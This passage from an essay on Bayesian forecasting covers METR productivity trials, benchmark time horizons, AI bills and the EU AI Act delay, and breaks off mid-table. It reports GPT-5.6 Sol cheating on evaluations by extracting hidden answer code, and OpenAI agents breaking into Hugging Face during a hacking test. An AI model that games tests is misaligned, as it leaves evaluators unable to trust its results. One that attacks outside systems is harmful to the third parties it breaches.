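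The result also affects how far she should trust the study. Someone who gave the claim a 5% chance beforehand should lower the chance that the study is valid from 60% to 31%, because the positive result more likely came from a flawed study. Someone who gave the claim 90% should raise it to 71%. Becoming more suspicious of a study because its result is surprising is therefore reasonable, but the ratio of 2.75 already accounts for this. Recalculating the ratio with 31% in place of 60% would count the same doubt twice.

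### When the result itself is uncertain

Sometimes a forecaster doesn't know what the result was. Suppose a colleague comes back from a conference and thinks the invented study was positive, but he may have misheard. Bayes' rule starts from a fact, and she doesn't have one about the study. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. She works out what her forecast would be after each possible result, then averages those forecasts using her current probability for each result:

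new forecast = P(positive) × forecast if positive + P(negative) × forecast if negative

To keep the arithmetic short, we can assume that the study's method is sound. A positive result would raise her forecast from 50% to 89%, and a negative one would lower it to 18%. If she is now 70% sure that the result was positive, her forecast should be 0.7 × 89% + 0.3 × 18%, or 68%.

The 70% has to be her own probability of a positive result after hearing the colleague, not his reliability. Before he spoke, she gave a positive result a 45% chance. If he is right 70% of the time, his report raises that to 66%, and her forecast goes to 65%. The rule also assumes that his remark is relevant to the claim only as evidence of the study's result.

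### METR's trial of experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial whose result contradicted almost everyone's predictions. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. Together they completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and were paid $150 an hour. When they could use AI, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

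| | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | −38% |
| Developers' prediction | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured change | +19% |

The 95% interval ran from +2% to +39%. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the result is more than five standard errors from the developers' prediction and about eight from the experts'. Chance is a very poor explanation for gaps that large, so how far the trial should move a forecast depends mostly on how much these developers resemble the people the forecast is about.

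Becker and colleagues looked at 21 features of the setting that might have caused the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence against six, and the other ten were unclear. Many of the five were specific to the setting, and they warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models wouldn't help the same developers. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether AI speeds up research inside AI companies, and gives only a 30% chance that the finding carries over. If it doesn't, she again gives the result a probability of 0.45 whether or not AI speeds up that research. Even a trial that measured the effect in its own setting perfectly would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.

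The trial is better evidence about self-reports. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developers believed afterward that it had taken about 80. Their estimate of the time saved was only four percentage points lower than before they did the work. Engineers who report a 20% saving may therefore have saved nothing, so such a report has a likelihood ratio close to 1. METR (2026) still considers surveys a useful complement to other evidence because they are cheap and can address questions that are otherwise hard to study, though respondents struggle with complicated quantitative questions.

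Results about AI tools also go out of date. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant found that newer models needed far less guidance, and thought it would be a mistake to cite the result three months later. He had also kept important or daunting tasks out of the study because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

### A follow-up with missing tasks

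That last problem grew worse when METR (2026) repeated the experiment, starting in August 2025. The new trial had 57 developers, including ten from the original, who worked on more than 800 tasks for $50 an hour. METR estimated that AI changed completion time by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new recruits (interval −15% to +9%). METR described the data as only very weak evidence about how much the speed-up had grown.

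Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they were withholding tasks from it. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. Another completed none of the tasks he was randomly assigned to do without AI.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI saves no time on 70 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and saves 80% on the other 30. AI then cuts her total time by 24%. If she withholds 20 of those 30 tasks from a trial, it will measure a cut of only 10% on the remaining 80.

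METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds for this reason. A bias whose direction is known weakens the evidence mainly on one side. Taken at face value, the result for returning developers is about ten times as probable if AI saves them 18% of their time as if it saves 40%. Selection greatly reduces that ratio, because a true saving of 40% could easily have produced a measured 18%, but it doesn't make a continued slowdown more plausible. Other faults, such as the difficulty of recording time when a developer runs several agents at once, weaken the evidence more generally.

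Readers drew different conclusions from the follow-up. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reported that the follow-up left the estimate for the original group essentially unchanged, although that estimate had moved from 19% slower to 18% faster. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complained about posts that presented an 18% productivity boost as an established finding. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), deliberately chose values that favoured AI to account for the missing tasks and developers, and reached a speed-up of 20%. Its author warned that this figure was not a best guess.

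Daniel Kokotajlo, whose published forecast uses coding speed-up as an input, treated the new recruits' 4% (a factor of 1.04) as something like a lower bound. He estimated a factor of two, using other evidence that included a staff survey at Anthropic. This is a sensible use of the follow-up, but most of the estimate rests on other sources, and the 2025 trial gives reason to discount the survey.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

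Experimenters can also have complete data and still not know how to score them. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
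|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The lowest and highest values are 4.6 doublings apart, which is 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Counting every attempt as a failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, but counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. METR considered none of the values robust.

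Jeffrey's rule suits this case. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose a forecaster would give a 45% chance that horizons are doubling every four months or faster if Sol's true horizon is near 11 hours, and a 70% chance if it is several times longer. She gives the longer horizon a 20% chance, so her forecast should be 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 70% = 50%. If her forecast was already 50%, she has no reason to change it.

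METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A forecaster shouldn't count that conclusion as new evidence for the trend, because METR used the trend to reach it.

### Undoing an update after a correction

METR has also had to correct its time horizons. Its curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t as

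1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. METR (2026) explains that its software had included a penalty on large values of β, which made the curves too shallow. For strong models, this moved the point where the curve crosses 50% towards longer tasks. The fix of 3 March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

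A forecaster who used the old figures should replace the likelihood ratio she took from them:

corrected odds = current odds ÷ old likelihood ratio × new likelihood ratio

In the earlier invented example, the record was 5 hours and METR then measured a model at 12 hours. With a spread of 0.3 doublings, that result favoured the faster trend by a ratio of 1.83 and moved the forecaster from 50% to 65%. Suppose separate evidence with a ratio of 2 has since moved her to 79%. If METR withdrew the 12-hour result completely, she should divide her odds by 1.83, which gives 67%. Subtracting the 15 points she had added would wrongly give 64%, because the same ratio moves a forecast by a different number of points depending on where the forecast starts.

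If METR corrects the figure instead, the new ratio depends on how both models' horizons change. If both fall by 20%, the number of doublings between them stays the same, and she has nothing to undo. But if the new model's horizon falls from 12 hours to 9.6 and the older model's falls only from 5 to 4.5, the growth between them fits the slower trend better. The ratio becomes 0.54, and her forecast should drop from 79% to 52%. She also has to check whether the 12-hour figure affected how she judged any later evidence.

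A correction that affects the newest models most therefore changes the apparent speed of progress. If horizons seemed to double every four months over a year, lowering only the last horizon by 20% would lengthen the doubling time to 4.5 months.

The mistake was also small beside other sources of uncertainty. METR had measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, close to the limit of its tasks, and explored what reasonable changes to the analysis would do:

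| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human times, by one method | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the second row, a better performance produces a lower score. When the model stops failing easy tasks, the fitted curve can be steeper and cross 50% at a shorter task length. The third row reflects uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR judged that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

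METR considers the choice of tasks an even larger source of uncertainty. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models made their gains in 2025. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours and wrote that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. One of the time horizon work's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision.

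### Benchmark trends against real research work

Even a precise benchmark might provide little evidence about ordinary work. METR can score most of its original tasks automatically, and they don't require a model to cooperate or compete with other agents. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that such tasks are so unrealistic that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to METR's use of a 50% success rate, which he considers far too low for reliable work.

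In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark trends with figures from inside AI companies. He estimated from the companies' data that Google's models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take people about 9 minutes (their "80% horizon"), and OpenAI's on tasks that take about 16 minutes. He had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from a general capability index were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also argued that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied.

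A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant, it would delay a forecast by about 20 months at the benchmark's recent pace. The delay could be much longer if the gap is widening, so the gap's growth rate matters more than its current size.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains figures that allow a rough check. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Placing each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and drawing METR's type of curve through the two points gives:

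| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data because they extend the curve far below two hours. If the success rate on the shorter group in October had been 48% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would have been 26 minutes, so the calculation's match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck.

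Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, unlike temperature, so claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down depend on the measure. The different growth rates illustrate this. A forecaster who wants to know when companies will let AI work without supervision should give more weight to the 80% horizon. Where a person can easily check the work and try again, the 50% horizon may be the better guide.

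Success rates on real work depend partly on which tasks people give to agents. OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the tasks in March are easy, and that agents complete 60% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, for an overall success rate of 50%. By October they complete 75% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, but 60% of their tasks are now hard. The overall rate falls to 48% even though the agents have improved at both kinds of task. A benchmark with fixed tasks avoids this problem. Success at OpenAI ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so even a modest change in the mix of tasks could noticeably change the overall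 rate.

The reason to follow the benchmark is that its trend has lasted. *METR Time Horizons* read METR's January update as showing growth of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, but still said the current rate suggested AGI in about three years. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a report in The Information that in November recent models could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is also about tenfold a year, so growth had not yet slowed.

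The new work by Kinniment and colleagues also gives Naam's side some support. It included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, said he wasn't surprised. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania had already cited an article by Naam as a reason to distrust extrapolated trends.

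Both kinds of data can be accurate about different work. The benchmark is strong evidence about software tasks that a program can check. A forecaster predicting the automation of research as a whole should give the benchmark less weight, because judgement may improve more slowly than performance on those tasks, and the November results make that more likely.

### How experts react to results

Large replication projects in psychology announce in advance which findings they will test, so researchers can be asked about their beliefs before and after the results arrive. In *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies*, McDiarmid, Tullett and colleagues (2021) did this for four such projects. The researchers they questioned revised their beliefs as much as they had predicted they would, but less than Bayes' rule required if they trusted the replications. Whether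 they revised too little therefore depends on how much they trusted them. Similarly, in the invented study at the start of this section, a forecaster who stops at 73% has moved too little if she trusts the method, but exactly the right amount if she has a 40% doubt about it.

*How do policymakers update their beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) suggests that policymakers also respond more to good news than to bad and give too little weight to the width of confidence intervals. Someone who ignores the interval would treat METR's estimate of an 18% time saving for ten returning developers as precise. Evidence can still change policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Telling mayors about research showing that reminder letters to taxpayers work made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely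 to send them.

AI forecasters faced a harder case in November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which prompted Lifland and colleagues' large revision. METR estimated a twofold speed-up, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. About 80% of the acceleration could be due to AI's role in research, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

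An outside forecaster who hasn't seen the evidence can only estimate how likely METR was to reach this conclusion if AI had doubled the pace of progress, and how likely if it hadn't. Naam notes that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. These explanations are consistent with the measured speed but, if correct, make it weaker evidence that AI is accelerating its own development.

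Experts revised their forecasts by very different amounts. Eli Lifland moved his median from about 2030 to 2027, as *Quickly, There's No Time* recounts. His colleague Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance that benchmark trends and other observations would accelerate as they did. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor changes and was surprised that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. In the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. For a forecaster who had already counted that figure, METR's report added only a somewhat higher estimate and confirmation from people outside the company, and the forecaster should have revised only for those.

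## How much should a law, a veto or a delay change a forecast?

News of a law, a veto or a delay should change a forecast of whether a rule will come into force more than a forecast of whether the rule will change what AI developers do. A doubtful bill can become certain to pass while developers carry on almost as before, and developers can change what they do when no law requires it.

### A bill with four stages

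Take another invented bill, which would make AI developers let outsiders test their strongest models. It needs a committee's approval, a vote in each of two chambers and the governor's signature. A forecaster gives it chances of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 at these stages, and multiplies the chances that remain:

| Last stage passed | Chances still to multiply | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 16.8% |
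| Committee | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 33.6% |
| First chamber | 0.7 × 0.8 | 56% |
| Second chamber | 0.8 | 80% |
| Governor | none | 100% |

Each time the bill passes a stage, the forecaster divides her forecast by the chance that it would pass that stage, so the committee's approval doubles the forecast and the governor's signature raises it by only a quarter. If the bill fails at any stage, the forecast falls to zero. Measured by squared changes, the governor's decision accounts for 24% of the movement the forecaster should expect over the bill's whole life, and the committee's decision accounts for 20%.

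The 0.7 has to be the chance for a bill that has already passed a committee and one chamber. If she used the rate for all bills, her forecast would be too low, because many of those bills never had the support that got this one this far. A vote's margin can also change the chances at later steps.

Now suppose the governor has promised to sign, and the forecaster gives the signing a 97% probability. Signing would then raise that forecast by only three percentage points, while a veto would lower it by 97. Her other forecasts that depend on the bill should already reflect the 97%.

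### How often do AI bills become law?

For real bills, the starting rate depends heavily on what one counts. In *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*, MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, counts 694 AI bills in US states in 2024, of which 90 (13%) became law. That rate is not far from the invented 16.8%.

The rate looks much higher in California. Tech Policy Press' *Tracking California's Proposed AI Legislation* lists 30 AI bills from the same year, and 20 of them passed both houses. Forecasters at the time put the governor's usual veto rate at about 15%, which would give a bill on that list a 0.67 × 0.85, or 57%, chance of becoming law. None of these figures is an official count. The list may also leave out bills that failed early, which would make the rate too high.

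Once a bill reaches the governor's desk, only the veto rate still matters. On these figures it then has an 85% chance.

### SB 1047 on the governor's desk

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to publish safety plans and follow them. According to Bustamante's summary, the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May 2024. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, amended it in August after advice from the industry. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom then had until 30 September to sign it, veto it or let it become law unsigned.

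An undated discussion from those weeks, *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, asked why forecasters put the chance of a veto at about 50% when the usual rate was 15%. Going from 15% to 50% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5.7. One commenter put the chance at 80%, which requires a ratio of 23, and another put it at 60%, which requires 8.5.

Their evidence was opposition from large technology companies and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, together with Newsom's apparent presidential ambitions. Seven Democrats had also voted against the bill. For the 80% to be right, opposition like this would have to be 23 times as common among the bills Newsom vetoes as among those he signs. Nobody in the discussion had counted how common it was in either group. One commenter believed that Pelosi had never before spoken out against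 a state bill by a California Democrat. If so, the usual veto rate was a poor guide, but there were no similar cases from which to calculate a better rate.

On 17 September Newsom said he was worried about the bill's "chilling effect" on AI development, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). *AI 82 The Governor Ponders*, that week's edition of an AI newsletter, noted that market odds had dropped in response. On 20 September, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave 77% to a veto, 17% to a signature and 6% to the bill becoming law unsigned. Someone who looked only at the price for a signature would have missed about a quarter of the bill's 23% chance of becoming law. A separate yes-or-no market on the same site was at 26%.

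If the remark was the only news as the price fell from 50% to 23%, traders treated it as about three times as likely to come from a governor who would veto the bill as from one who wouldn't. But the 50% figure has no exact date, and without daily prices we can't tell how much of the fall came from the remark.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Metaculus's final forecast was 1%, but the question closed a day after the veto, so the 1% isn't evidence of foresight. The legislature could still have overridden the veto with two-thirds of both houses, though that would have been unusual, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill had received 48 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, six short of two-thirds. Polymarket's market on the bill stayed open until 30 September in case of an override, according to the rules in Struct's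 *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill*. The last trades on that page priced a yes at a tenth of a cent.

A forecaster who had relied on the 15% veto rate would have a Brier score of 0.72, compared with 0.25 for the 50% forecast and 0.05 for Manifold's 23% chance that the bill would become law. One case can't show that the usual rate was the wrong starting point, because a bill with an 85% chance of becoming law fails about one time in seven.

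### What the veto implied for the next bill

The veto stopped SB 1047 from becoming law, but it was much weaker evidence about whether California would regulate advanced AI at all. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if it was based on evidence and science. But such a statement is easy to make, and a governor who meant to block every serious AI bill might have made it too.

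Newsom also objected that the bill was too narrow in some ways and too broad in others. Traders discussing his veto message under Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* first disagreed about whether he wanted a stronger or a weaker bill, then agreed that he had asked for both, with rules that covered smaller models but fewer uses. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi did not believe that Newsom had vetoed the bill for being too narrow, but expected him to sign other AI bills.

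The bills Newsom had signed were better evidence than what he wrote. Platformer's *Can AI regulation survive the First Amendment?* pointed to the 18 other AI bills he had approved, and guessed that he would sign another version of SB 1047, perhaps the next year. Someone opposed to AI regulation in general would have been unlikely to sign those 18 bills. They were weaker evidence that he would accept rules on the most advanced models, since many of them dealt with misuse of AI.

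On 8 June 2025, Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 47%. In September the legislature passed SB 53, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes as a weaker sequel to SB 1047. The bill drew on a working group's recommendations on transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Newsom, who had convened the group after vetoing SB 1047, signed the bill, and the Manifold question resolved to yes on 4 October. The 47% isn't comparable with the 23% for SB 1047, because any AI safety law signed that year would have counted. But anyone who had taken the veto as near proof that California wouldn't regulate AI developers had to revise their forecast substantially within a year.

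### The EU's postponement

The EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and border control, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2025, executives from 46 large European companies asked for a two-year pause on the Act's main obligations. A European Commission spokesman replied that there would be "no stop the clock, no grace period, no pause", according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, but four months later the Commission proposed a delay.

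An official denial is often weak evidence, because officials have reasons to deny a change until they announce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gave a delay a 40% chance. She thinks the Commission would flatly deny a delay with probability 0.9 if it wasn't going to propose one and 0.6 if it was, since an early admission would encourage companies to stop preparing. The denial should lower her forecast only to 31%. A few weeks later, Bertuzzi (2025), in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act*, still treated a delay as possible and expected no decision before September.

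The proposal then went through these stages:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the changes |
| 18 March 2026 | Two committees of the European Parliament back them, 101 to 9 with 8 abstentions |
| Between 18 March and 7 May | Negotiations collapse |
| 7 May | Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reach a provisional agreement |
| 16 June | Parliament approves it |
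| 8 July | Formal adoption |
| 27 July | The changes enter into force |

The early dates come from PPC Land's *Brussels AI Act talks collapse but the August 2026 deadline holds* (2026), and the May and June dates come from Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). The last two come from AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

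No market price or dated series of forecasts for the postponement seems to exist, so we can only work out how the events should have changed a forecast. The collapse should have lowered it, mainly because little time was left before 2 August. But the deadline also gave both sides a reason to try again, since the rules would take effect without an agreement. The deal of 7 May removed most of the doubt. According to Sidley, Parliament meant to finish before the deadline, so the remaining steps were like a governor's promised signature. A forecaster who was at 95% after the deal could add at most five points for the June vote, the July adoption and the publication combined.

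The postponement also covered only some of the AI Act's duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the regulation postponed many high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) reports that enforcement of the duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, began on 2 August 2026. Forecasters should therefore have added more than a year to their estimates of when European employers must meet the rules for hiring software, but they had little reason to change their forecasts of how the leading AI companies would test their models.

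### From adoption to a change in behaviour

To forecast whether a rule will change what developers do, the forecaster can extend the multiplication:

P(change) = P(adoption) × P(enforcement) × P(compliance) × P(effect)

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened. "Effect" means that complying makes developers do something they wouldn't otherwise have done. Suppose the four-stage bill has passed the first chamber, so the chance of adoption is 56%, and she gives the other steps invented chances of 70%, 80% and 40%. The chance that the bill changes developers' behaviour is then 12.5%. If the bill becomes law, the chance of adoption rises by 44 points, but the chance of changed behaviour rises by only about 10 points, to 22.4%.

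The last factor deserves the most thought. *AI 82 The Governor Ponders* defended SB 1047 as a light-touch bill that let companies design their own safety plans, and noted that many were already doing something similar. That was a good argument for signing the bill, but it also implied the bill would change little at first. Its effect might have come later, if competition had tempted a company to drop its plan.

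The formula leaves out companies that comply without enforcement or start preparing before a bill passes. Where these cases matter, she should add their probability separately. Otherwise she will credit the law's adoption with changes that had already begun.

On 9 May 2026, a Manifold market with few traders, *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action*, gave a 63% chance of a formal step against a leading AI developer during 2026. A formal request for information would count, so the chance of a fine could still be very small.

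### Binding law and voluntary promises in the United States

Market odds of a federal AI safety rule in the US fell during 2026. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, a market on whether a new law or executive order would impose at least one safety requirement on a private AI company that year, stood at 26% on 9 May. A separate, very thinly traded Manifold market on the same question had stood at 37% on 8 January.

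The fall may not reflect any news. With a constant hazard rate, a 37% chance on 8 January would have fallen to 26% by 9 May because nothing had happened. Thin markets also move for trivial reasons. Orrery's *The market moved*, a page generated from Polymarket prices, shows a similar question falling seven points in a day to 23%. The page suggests that traders may have had new information, but the market's total volume was $151.51, so a single small bet could have caused the drop.

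On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord was voluntary (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026), so it didn't meet Manifold's condition of a new requirement.

A voluntary accord is certain to be adopted once the companies sign, but it isn't legally enforced, so compliance depends on their willingness. If the forecaster assigns a probability of 0.5 to compliance and 0.3 to effect (both invented), the accord has a 15% chance of changing what the companies do, compared with 22.4% for the signed law. The signatures are also weak evidence of the companies' intentions. If a company would sign with probability 0.95 when it planned real changes and 0.8 when it planned none, its signature has a likelihood ratio of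 only 1.2.

A company's actions are more informative when they require it to give something up or let outsiders check it. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, described in the previous section, was possible only because the company gave METR access. Embedded evaluators work inside a company but don't answer to it. According to Zvi, OpenAI had also announced by early December 2026 that it would allow some form of them, but how much they can see will matter more than the announcement.

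A company's own pause doesn't raise the problem of enforcement, because the company that decides on it also carries it out. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If time horizons double every four months, two weeks is about a ninth of a doubling, so the pause would leave OpenAI's horizon at most about 8% shorter than it would otherwise have been. If competitors carried on, the effect on the leading model's horizon would be even smaller. OpenAI announced a wider pause in September and still released a new flagship model in November.

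These pauses hardly change a forecast of capabilities, but they can change a forecast of what companies will do. They matter most to someone who thought no leading developer would ever stop training over safety concerns.

In early December, the debate over binding federal law was still about what it should contain. Zvi reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just published an essay that made a five-part proposal for AI legislation and described the steps Anthropic was taking without it. There is no clear record that Congress had passed binding safety requirements by then. With less than a month left in 2026, any federal rule that year would most likely come from an executive order, which a president can sign without waiting for Congress.

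### When an incident raises both risk and regulation

A serious AI accident can show that the technology is more dangerous than people thought and make legislators more willing to act. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. By September, OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

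In the following invented example, a forecaster revises both her estimate of the danger and her forecast of a law:

| | Before the incident | After the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a binding safety law | 20% | 50% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the law | 10% | 15% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 6% | 9% |
| Overall risk | 9.2% | 12% |

She should revise both her estimate of the danger and the chance of a law, which would raise her forecast to 12%. She should then lower it to 9% if the law passes or raise it to 15% if it fails. Revising only the danger would raise her forecast to 13.8%, while revising only the chance of a law would lower it to 8%, even though she had learned that AI was more dangerous than she had believed.

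In the example, the incident raised both the chance of regulation and the total risk, although the law reduces the risk in both columns. An observer who watched only the totals would see them rise together and might wrongly conclude that regulation causes the risk.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, Lifland and Kokotajlo's group, decided to forecast only on the assumption that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then it had been unclear whether its forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed that no slowdowns would occur. The group thought a forecast without slowdowns would be more informative than an attempt to guess how likely each degree of slowdown was.

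The assumption makes disagreements easier to interpret, because two people who differ only about politics will now give the same date. But the forecast no longer answers the question of when a given AI system will probably arrive. To get that, a reader has to add the missing part:

overall forecast = P(no slowdown) × forecast without one + P(slowdown) × forecast with one

Suppose a published forecast gives a 50% chance by the end of 2028 if development continues at full speed. A reader thinks there is a 25% chance of a substantial slowdown, which would cut the 50% to 20%, so her overall forecast is 42.5%. If a new law raised the chance of a slowdown to 50%, her overall forecast would fall to 35%. The published 50% would not change, because it already assumes full speed.

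Such a forecast is also hard to score. OpenAI paused some training in the same month that the AI Futures Project adopted the assumption, so on a strict reading the condition had already failed. If 2029 begins without the predicted system, somebody will have to decide whether the slowdowns were large enough that the forecast shouldn't count as wrong.

Even a clear rule for this wouldn't make the scoring fair, because people are more likely to slow AI down when it is advancing quickly. Imagine a hundred worlds, half with fast progress and half with slow. At full speed, the system arrives by the deadline in 80% of the fast worlds and 20% of the slow ones, so the correct forecast at full speed is 50%. If governments or companies intervene in 25 of the fast worlds and 5 of the slow ones, 70 worlds remain at full speed. The system arrives on time in 20 of the 25 remaining fast worlds and 9 of the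 45 remaining slow ones, or 41% overall. A forecaster who correctly said 50% would look overconfident if she were scored only on those 70 worlds.

One reader of the August forecast asked for a matching series on policy and governance, which they called half the battle. Another, who had forecast the automation of jobs for Metaculus, replied that they had been loosely tracking the chance of a pause but had no detailed model. The AI Futures Project's model can now estimate how much a cut in computing power would slow progress. To get an unconditional date, readers still have to estimate the chance that anyone will impose such a cut.

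## What should a record of forecast changes contain?

A record of forecast changes, or rationale log, should contain enough for a reader to work out why each forecast changed, and to reverse the change if the reason turns out to be wrong. That reader is often the forecaster, who may forget her reasons within a year or two. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) pieces together old forecasts of when AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland's median moved from 2038 to 2035 during the first half of 2024. "I forget why I updated," he wrote, though he thought it had something to do with spending time around people who expected AI sooner.

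### A complete entry

The following entry is invented, and so is the Ledger test, a benchmark of accounting tasks:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 12 January 2027 |
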